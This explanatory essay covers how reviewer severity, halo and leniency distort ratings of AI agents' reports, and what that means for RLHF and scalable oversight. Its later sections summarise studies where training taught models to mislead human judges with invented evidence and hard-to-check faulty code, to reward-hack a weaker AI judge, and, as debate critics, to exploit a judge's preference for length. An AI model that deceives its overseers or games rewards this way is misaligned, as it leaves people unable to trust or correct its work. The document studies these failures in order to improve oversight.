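Agent A's odds of approval are 4 to 1 with the lenient reviewer (80% against 20%) and 0.67 to 1 with the strict one (40% against 60%). Agent B's are 1.5 to 1 and 0.25 to 1. The odds differ sixfold between reviewers for both agents, so the reviewers' severities differ by log 6, or 1.79. With average severity set at zero, the lenient reviewer's severity, ρ, is −0.90 and the strict reviewer's is 0.90. Agent A's quality is log 4 − 0.90 = 0.49, and agent B's is log 1.5 − 0.90 = −0.49. A reviewer of average severity would approve about 62% of A's reports and 38% of B's.

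The corrected order isn't certain, because two of the four groups contain only ten reports and chance could produce a gap of this size. The company could have avoided the problem by giving each reviewer a random half of each agent's reports. At the same approval rates, A would then have had 60 reports approved and B 40, and the company wouldn't have needed a statistical model. Statistical correction is most useful when the company has already collected the scores or can't divide the work evenly.

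### Why reviewers must score some of the same work

Now suppose the strict reviewer scores only agent A's reports and approves 40%, while the lenient one scores only agent B's and approves 60%. A's lower approval rate could be due to worse work or to the stricter reviewer. Adding 1 to both A's quality and the strict reviewer's severity leaves every predicted score unchanged, so it's impossible to tell from these scores which explanation is right.

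The model can compare reviewers only if they score some of the same reports, but not every pair has to overlap. If the manager and a colleague both score some reports, and the colleague and a third reviewer both score others, the model can compare all three. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) suggest having three to five people rate each piece of work, but they warn that this isn't enough if separate groups of raters never score the same material. A small company could mix the same 20 reports into every reviewer's monthly pile. At ten minutes per report, those 20 would take each reviewer a little over three hours.

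Having reviewers score some of the same work shows only which of them are stricter than others. The statistical model usually sets the reviewers' average severity at zero, so it can't detect leniency that they all share.

The ordinary model also assumes that each reviewer's severity is constant and that all reviewers are equally consistent. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, consider both assumptions unrealistic in many settings. In their version, a score can depend on the piece of work the reviewer saw just before, and her ability to tell good work from bad can change as she gets tired or learns. Severity can also drift over months (*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, 2026), so a company should repeat the overlap instead of measuring severity once. One severity number per reviewer may not be enough either.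 Zhang and Esposito's reviewer B, for example, was much stricter than A about delays but hardly stricter about conversation structure.

### What the model found in ratings of AI output

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to ratings that OpenAI released from its research on summarising news articles. Fifteen trained people had scored summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including AI models, human writers and a program that copied an article's first three sentences.

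The raters did not agree well, despite their training. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, they reached 0.50 for accuracy and 0.31 for coherence. These figures are low partly because the raters gave so many 7s, and such measures come out low when nearly all the scores are the same. For accuracy, two raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time. Three of the fifteen raters were consistently harsh, and one of those also kept to the middle of the scale.

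The correction changed the ranking. On raw averages, the best AI model was one trained on human-written summaries, and a model trained on human feedback came third. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback came first, ahead of the human-written summaries. The severe rater who favoured middling scores had rated one of these two models, which may have lowered its raw average.

This doesn't show that the new order is right. Nobody had true scores for the summaries, and many summaries had only one rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted the statistical model to each source separately, because a version that included the source could not be estimated. Separate fits may have different zero points, which alone could move a model up or down the order. Their study, which they call a proof of concept, is better evidence that raters varied in severity than that the correction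 worked.

AI judges also differ in severity, so a company can add one to the model as another reviewer, but AI judges can share a bias. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to scores that eight people gave to 1,600 machine-written summaries, and separately to scores from 17 small AI models. The AI panel's quality estimates were more reliable than the human panel's (0.95 against 0.86), partly because it had more judges. Yet the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when the researchers compared the larger AI models with the three human experts. Some of the gap therefore came from weak judges on both sides, but high reliability within one panel didn't guarantee agreement with the other.

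The AI and human panels also struggled with different tasks. Cong and colleagues called a score hard to judge if the ratings remained far from the model's prediction. By that measure, checking whether a summary matched its source was hard in 75% of cases for the AI models and 51% for people. Judging coherence was hard in 35% of cases for the AI models and 57% for people. If stronger models show the same pattern, a company would gain more by pairing an AI judge with a person than with a second AI judge, and the person should check the facts.

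The model can also reveal a scale that doesn't work. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. On questions about violence and genocide, the steps between answers came out in the wrong order, so "strongly agree" could be easier to reach than "agree". The AI models still agreed well with each other on most questions, including the one about violence. If the finance manager's nine-point scale had this fault, she could merge neighbouring points until the steps were in the right order. Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the nine AI models significantly stricter, so a company that uses AI judges should keep the form the same from month to month.

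### Warning reviewers about their errors

Correcting scores afterwards can't recover what a reviewer missed or give her a better standard to judge by, so companies have tried to train raters. The older courses, called rater-error training, describe halo and leniency and tell raters to avoid them.

John Bernardin and Earl Pence tested such training in 1980. It reduced signs of halo and leniency in people's ratings but made the ratings less accurate. The title of their paper gives "new response sets" as the cause, meaning new habits the trained raters had picked up for filling in the form.

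For example, suppose an agent's report deserves an 8 for each of figures, explanations and clarity. A reviewer who has just learned that high, similar scores are suspicious might give it a 7, a 5 and a 6. Her scores would look more careful, but all three would be too low, because she had learned what ratings should look like without learning what an 8 is.

### Teaching a common standard

Frame-of-reference training teaches what each score means by having people rate worked examples and then comparing their scores with experts' scores. Bernardin and Buckley proposed it in 1981 as an alternative to warning people about rating errors. Two meta-analyses, by Woehr and Huffcutt in 1994 and by Roch and colleagues in 2012, found that it makes ratings more accurate.

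In *Beyond rating accuracy*, Gorman, Jackson and colleagues combined four studies with 471 students to see where the gain comes from. They randomly assigned 302 of the students to 45 minutes of frame-of-reference training. The others spent the same time hearing the definitions and watching a general video about assessing performance. Everyone then watched videos of a weak manager and a strong one and rated them on a scale from 1 to 5.

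Training made little difference to ratings of the strong manager, who averaged 3.86 overall from trained raters and 3.93 from untrained ones. The weak manager got 2.67 from trained raters and 2.94 from untrained ones. Experts had given him 2.7 on four of the five dimensions. Trained raters scored him higher than untrained raters did on how well he confronted the employee, so harshness alone doesn't explain their ratings.

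| Source of the differences between scores | Trained raters | Untrained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Which manager they were rating | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Raters differing over how far apart the two managers were | 13.0% | 22.8% |
| Unexplained differences | 25.4% | 39.6% |

The study used only two videos, so something else about those two managers might explain the result. The untrained group also had no practice video, and practice alone might have helped. Still, if the pattern holds for agents, training should help most with faulty reports, which matter most to the finance manager.

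A more serious doubt, from Adler and colleagues' case against ratings, is that neither kind of training has markedly improved ratings in real organisations. The critics blame supervisors' motives rather than a lack of ability. That explanation fits reviewers of agents less well, but training won't help a manager who signs a bad report to meet an adoption target.

### A session for people who review agents

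The following session adapts Gorman and colleagues' procedure for the finance agent's reports. Beforehand, two experienced accountants check six old reports against the ledger, the invoices and the agent's log. They agree on a score for each dimension and write down the evidence for it. Most of the reports should have faults, since Gorman and colleagues recommend extra practice with poor work. The set should include at least one report that is well written but wrong and one that is clumsily written but right.

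1. The trainer hands out the scale, with its examples of conduct, and reads each definition and scale point aloud.
2. The group looks at two of the reports together. The trainer shows which invoice or log entry puts each report at its level.
3. Everyone scores a third report alone, with access to the same evidence. It should be good in some respects and bad in others.
4. The trainer writes all the scores on a board. Suppose the scores for support are 8, 7, 6 and 3. Each reviewer says what she opened and what she concluded from it.
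5. The trainer reveals that the agreed score is 3 and opens the invoice. A reviewer who never looked at it needs to change how she checks. One who saw the wrong supplier and still gave a 6 needs to change what she thinks a 6 means.
6. The group repeats steps 3 to 5 with the remaining reports.

Budget reports take longer to check than a short video takes to watch, so the session would probably last two or three hours. The reviewers should be free to challenge the agreed scores. If the accountants are wrong about how to treat prepaid rent, the reviewers will all learn the same mistake, and their scores will become more consistent but less accurate.

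There seems to be no published trial of frame-of-reference training for people who review AI agents. In most of the existing experiments, students rated people on video and didn't have to find a missed check in a 300-step log. A company could run its own trial by training a random half of its reviewers, then comparing the two halves on the same reports with planted errors before training the rest.

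### Calibration meetings

Many companies hold calibration meetings, in which managers compare the ratings they propose to give and justify them to one another. In Adler and colleagues' paper, the defenders of ratings call this a trend "with considerable merit" for making ratings accurate and comparable, but they report no test of whether it does. Calibration also takes time. A survey cited in the paper found that managers spend about 210 hours a year on managing performance, including calibration.

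In a calibration meeting, unlike the training session, nobody has the right answer. The reviewers may converge on the truth, or on the opinion of whoever speaks first or is most senior, much as accountable raters seemed to move towards a supervisor's known opinion. If five reviewers, each with a reliability of 0.52, score independently, their average has a reliability of 0.84. If four of them adopt the first speaker's score, the average is no more reliable than one person's score.

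Meetings are more useful for sharing evidence. If only one reviewer opened the invoice, she can show it to the others, who wouldn't see it if the company just averaged their scores. To keep the scores independent, the company should collect them in writing before the meeting, and reviewers should discuss only the reports where they differ by, say, three points or more. The most junior person should speak first. A reviewer may change her score if someone shows her that she missed a fact or misread a scale point, and she should write down which it was. The company should keep both the original and revised scores.

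With both sets of scores, the company can also find out whether the meetings are worth holding. It includes ten reports with known errors among those under review and checks whether the average private score or the average score after discussion is closer to each report's true score. If the scores after discussion are no closer, the reviewers could spend the meeting time reading more reports.

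## Using human ratings to train and oversee more capable AI

If the finance manager overrates confidently worded reports, she will sign a few bad ones. An agent trained on her scores will start to sound confident in all its reports, including the wrong ones, because training reinforces whatever she scored highly.

The simplest way to let ratings steer an AI is to have it produce several versions of its work and keep the one with the highest rating. Suppose the agent writes 16 versions of each report, and

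rating = quality + shared bias + noise

Suppose a reviewer's rating is the sum of an output's quality, a bias that all reviewers share (such as a liking for polish), and the reviewer's own error. Suppose also that these three are independent and follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve averages 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. One reviewer's ratings have a variance of 3, so the highest of 16 ratings averages 1.766 × √3 = 3.06 points above the mean, and quality, bias and error each contribute a third of that. With unlimited reviewers, the individual errors average out and the variance falls to 2. The highest rating then averages 1.766 × √2 = 2.50 points above the mean, half from quality and half from bias.

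| Ratings used to pick the best of 16 | Gain in quality | Gain in shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Unlimited reviewers | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Perfect ratings | 1.77 | 0 |

Adding reviewers makes the chosen reports better, but also more biased. It can also mislead the company about its progress, because with unlimited reviewers the ratings rise by 2.50 while quality rises by only 1.25. The company would do better to reduce the bias that reviewers share. If a checklist halved that bias, a single reviewer would raise quality by 1.18, nearly as much as unlimited reviewers without the checklist, and the chosen reports would become only 0.29 more biased.

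The problem gets worse when the work is too hard for the reviewer to judge. If her ratings reflect only half of each difference in quality, picking the highest-rated of 16 raises quality by 0.59 and bias by 1.18.

Training is also a much more extensive search than a choice among 16 versions, so it is more likely to find rare tricks. Suppose one version in 50 quotes an invented email so convincing that every reviewer gives that version the top score. A company that picks the top-rated of 16 versions will choose one of these 28% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁶), rising to 87% if it picks from 100.

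### Which rating errors do the most damage

When the version with the highest score wins, leniency does no harm if it raises every score equally, and a reviewer's severity does no harm if that reviewer scores all 16 versions. If different reviewers score different versions, differences in their severity add noise to the scores, but the company can correct much of it.

Bias that all reviewers share is far more dangerous than bias that varies between them, because averaging can't remove it and selection amplifies it. The halo effect is a shared bias if all reviewers are prone to it. If good prose raises every reviewer's score for the explanations, a company that selects reports on that score will also select for good prose, even though it asked only about evidence.

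Deficiency can also do serious damage. If no reviewer opens the invoices, selection won't make the agent's citations more accurate, and it may make them less accurate if checking invoices takes the agent's effort away from things reviewers notice. For example, if citation accuracy has a correlation of −0.5 with everything the reviewers can see, raising the visible part by 1.77 lowers citation accuracy by 0.88.

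| Error in the ratings | What happens when the highest score wins |
|---|---|
| Contamination or halo shared by all reviewers | Selection amplifies it |
| Deficiency | The unchecked quality doesn't improve and may get worse |
| Differences in severity between reviewers | They slow improvement, but a company can correct for them |
| Random error | It slows improvement, but averaging reduces it |
| Uniform leniency | Nothing |

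Leniency ranks higher on this list when a company uses a pass mark. Suppose it trains the agent on every report that scores at least one standard deviation above the average quality. A perfect reviewer would pass 16% of the reports, and their quality would average 1.53 standard deviations above the mean. A reviewer who scores every report one standard deviation too high would pass half of them, and their quality would average only 0.80 standard deviations above the mean.

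Leniency can do harm even without a pass mark, because rating scales have a maximum score. Suppose a reviewer with perfect judgment is so generous that eight of the 16 versions get full marks. The company then has to pick one of the eight at random, and the expected gain in quality falls from 1.77 to 0.76. That is less than the 1.02 it would get from the biased, noisy reviewer in the first table. Asking reviewers which of two versions is better avoids this problem, but it doesn't correct for a taste they all share.

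### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects people's ability to judge the answers. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers paid them more for correct judgments.

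| Task and source of the reward | Change in how often people approved | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were barely more accurate, but the models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read, contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and often passed every test the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on each program than before (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become careless.

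The flawed reward is the most likely cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. But the programming result comes from training on a deficient check, not strictly on human approval. The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people tended to write simple tests themselves. The models are also obsolete, and the judges might have done better with more time.

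A company can look for the same effect in its own agent by fully checking 100 reports from before training and 100 from after against the ledger. If the number of reports that reviewers approve rises from 80 to 90 but the number of sound ones stays at 80, the training has made the agent better at getting approval but not at writing reports. The company should not use these checks as a reward, or they will no longer be an independent measure.

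Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern with a newer model and an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answer correct. The reward kept rising after accuracy started to fall. Researchers call this reward hacking because the model earns more reward by exploiting the judge's errors. Averaging eight verdicts on each answer did not prevent it, probably because all eight came from the same judge and shared its systematic errors.

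### Does debate depend on how people err?

Debate is a scalable oversight method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which one won. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to refute.

Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve problems and, as a critic, to argue that the solver's answers were wrong. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes it won, and the critic's was the rest. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. With debate, accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling, which matters more if a company has no answer key to use in deciding when to stop training.

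But the critic also exploited the judge's preference for longer critiques. In early experiments, its critiques grew longer and longer until it won almost every debate, and the researchers had to limit them to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the players can do.

In 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell argued that human judges' biases make it uncertain whether true arguments will win, and called for experiments on how people judge debates. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since drawn on their paper for a research agenda and considers its ideas relevant to other oversight methods.

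A debate can consult more people to deal with random mistakes by judges, but systematic mistakes are harder to handle because a debater trained to win may steer the argument towards questions that most people get wrong. Irving and his colleagues at the Institute proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). They assume that people are wrong on at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose in advance up to that share of human answers to replace with whatever he likes. In theory, Alice can then win only if her argument would survive that many human errors.

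For instance, if people might be wrong on 1% of 10,000 equally common questions, Bob may overrule 100 answers. He could defeat an argument that depends on a single human judgment, but not one with 200 separate supports, any one of which would be enough.

The proposal has several problems, some of which it acknowledges. People may err on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but skilled debaters could draw nearly all of their questions from that 1%. A commenter asked how anyone could measure the error rate on questions with no known answers. The reply was that larger teams of experts with more time can provide better answers in some cases, and that otherwise developers could raise the assumed rate until the method stops being useful and then lower it slightly. The same commenter noted that all the questions relevant to one topic may make up less than 1% of the total. Bob could then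 overrule every one of them, and Alice would lose even if she was right.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are also pessimistic. They argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that debate may fail on tasks without clear standards because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same flaw. If the finance agent supports an explanation with five emails that all repeat one clerk's guess, a judge who treats them as independent evidence will be much too confident.

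### Two experiments with human judges

In October 2026, two experiments on people judging AI debates came to different conclusions. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about who had committed a crime in a detective story. One AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a tactic aimed at a known bias, such as padding its argument, using jargon, reasoning fallaciously or anchoring the reader early on. On average, these tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right.

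The researchers kept only debates in which the tactic had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so 8.6 points probably overstates the effect of typical attempts. No single tactic had a statistically significant effect. Only one side used a tactic in each debate, but training would probably teach both sides the same tactics, and their effects might partly cancel out.

Speaking order mattered more than the tactics. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side telling the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Having both sides write at the same time is one easy way to deal with that bias. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others, though this may be because better judges pay more attention to physical evidence. Liu and colleagues suggest having judges go through a checklist of evidence, logic and rebuttals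 before deciding, but they haven't tested it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) defend debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their experiments involved 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One group chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, a single AI argued for one of the statements, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

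The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, and the debate group's initial accuracy was almost nine points below the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy would therefore have risen by that much even if the debate had only confused everyone into guessing. The two groups' final scores also differed by about nine points, which could be due to chance with roughly 80 to 90 people in each group.

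Combining the judges' verdicts improved accuracy. When the researchers took the majority verdict of small groups and gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further.

AI judges gained less. Without assigned beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also told some AI judges to hold a mistaken belief and put them on panels with others that held the correct one. Increasing a panel from three to seven judges didn't reliably improve its verdicts when all the judges were copies of one model. In discussions, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

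These experiments did not test whether debate still works with human judges after training has rewarded the debaters for persuading them. The difference in capability between debater and judge may also matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

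### AI judges have rating errors too

AI judges can avoid some human weaknesses, but they make rating errors of their own. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked GPT-5-mini to rate the chief executives of S&P 500 companies. They told it to give the lowest score to the worst fifth, but it gave that score to only 0.2% of the executives. Having it rate five executives at a time spread the scores out more, but still only 0.8% received the lowest score.

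The leniency disappeared when the model had objective evidence. Rilke and Sliwka gave it data from an earlier experiment in which people had rated workers using imperfect but objective measures of performance. These raters were lenient when their ratings decided a worker's bonus. The model rated more accurately and showed no leniency, whether or not the researchers mentioned the bonus. A company should therefore give an AI judge the comparison with the ledger and the list of opened invoices as well as the finished report.

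Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, examined 12 AI judges with the same tools psychologists use on human raters. On 977 Portuguese essays scored from 0 to 1,000, the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average. Yet all 12 judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), so correlation alone would not have revealed the difference in strictness.

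With a pass mark, such a gap wrongly failed 56% of essays in the worst case. Adjusting the judge's scores to match a sample of human-scored essays cut this to 10%, and a sample of 30 to 100 essays was enough to remove most of the error that adjustment could remove. Replacing a judge with another version of it also shifted scores, by up to 133 points. A company that upgrades its judge halfway through training could mistake such a shift for a change in the agent.

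The AI judges also showed the halo effect, but Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that they showed more of it than trained people. Asking for a rating of each quality in a separate request halved the effect. Asking the same judge repeatedly made its scores more stable but not more accurate.

Adding different AI judges may not help much either. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time, only slightly more often than the best single judge (89.55%), because the strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes.

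### Does AI help repair human review?

A company can also keep human reviewers and give them AI assistance. But the reviewers may adopt the AI's mistakes, and then they would share a bias instead of each making different errors.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with short explanations, on questions where the model was unsure. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, which was not statistically significant. The study used only one model, people without specialist knowledge, and a test set of 122 questions, so a small benefit on the model's errors remains possible.

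Splitting questions into smaller ones for people to answer helped with some tasks but not with spotting deception. The model wrote smaller questions about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, but none about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

In a follow-up involving some of the same researchers, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive answers. They compared the majority verdict of three people with and without AI help.

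| | Without help | With a Claude Sonnet model's three top answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people did 7.3 points better on items the model got right. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would miss that its reviewers had become much worse at correcting the model. On detailed unsafe plans, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. The researchers had not designed the comparison to prove cause and effect, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change. But the same pattern appeared with a Gemini model and a different kind of help, and accuracy on that model's errors fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

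Telling people to check the AI's answer may not be enough. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, along with GPT-4's answers. The freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question online, and half of them also received research suggestions from GPT-4. Freelancers were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without them. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer without research.

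After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Some of the increase may be reasonable. Suppose 75% of answers are right and research exposes only 30% of the wrong ones. Someone who finds nothing against an answer should then raise her confidence in it from 75% to 81% (0.75 ÷ 0.925), even when the answer is wrong. The bigger problem may be that non-experts couldn't find the errors. Experts judged only 39% of GPT-4's research suggestions likely to help.

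People can still catch some of a model's mistakes. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people working without help were right and the Sonnet model wrong on 12.7% of the items, and the reverse on 15.5%. People's errors also correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than two models' errors did with each other (0.60). Choosing the right answer whenever either the person or the model had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%, from 65.3% for the model alone. But the researchers couldn't reliably tell which answer to trust. Across 260 set-ups, automatic methods for choosing between the person and the model, mostly based on how confident each was, averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two.

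A company with a slower but reliable check can record the reviewer's own verdict before showing her the AI's, then use that check on every item where the two disagree. With the error rates in that study, it would have to check at least 28% of items, and if the check always found the truth, accuracy would reach at least 78%. The people and the model were both wrong on the remaining 22%. Checking only disagreements would miss the items where both give the same wrong answer, so the company also needs to check a random sample of the items on which they agree.
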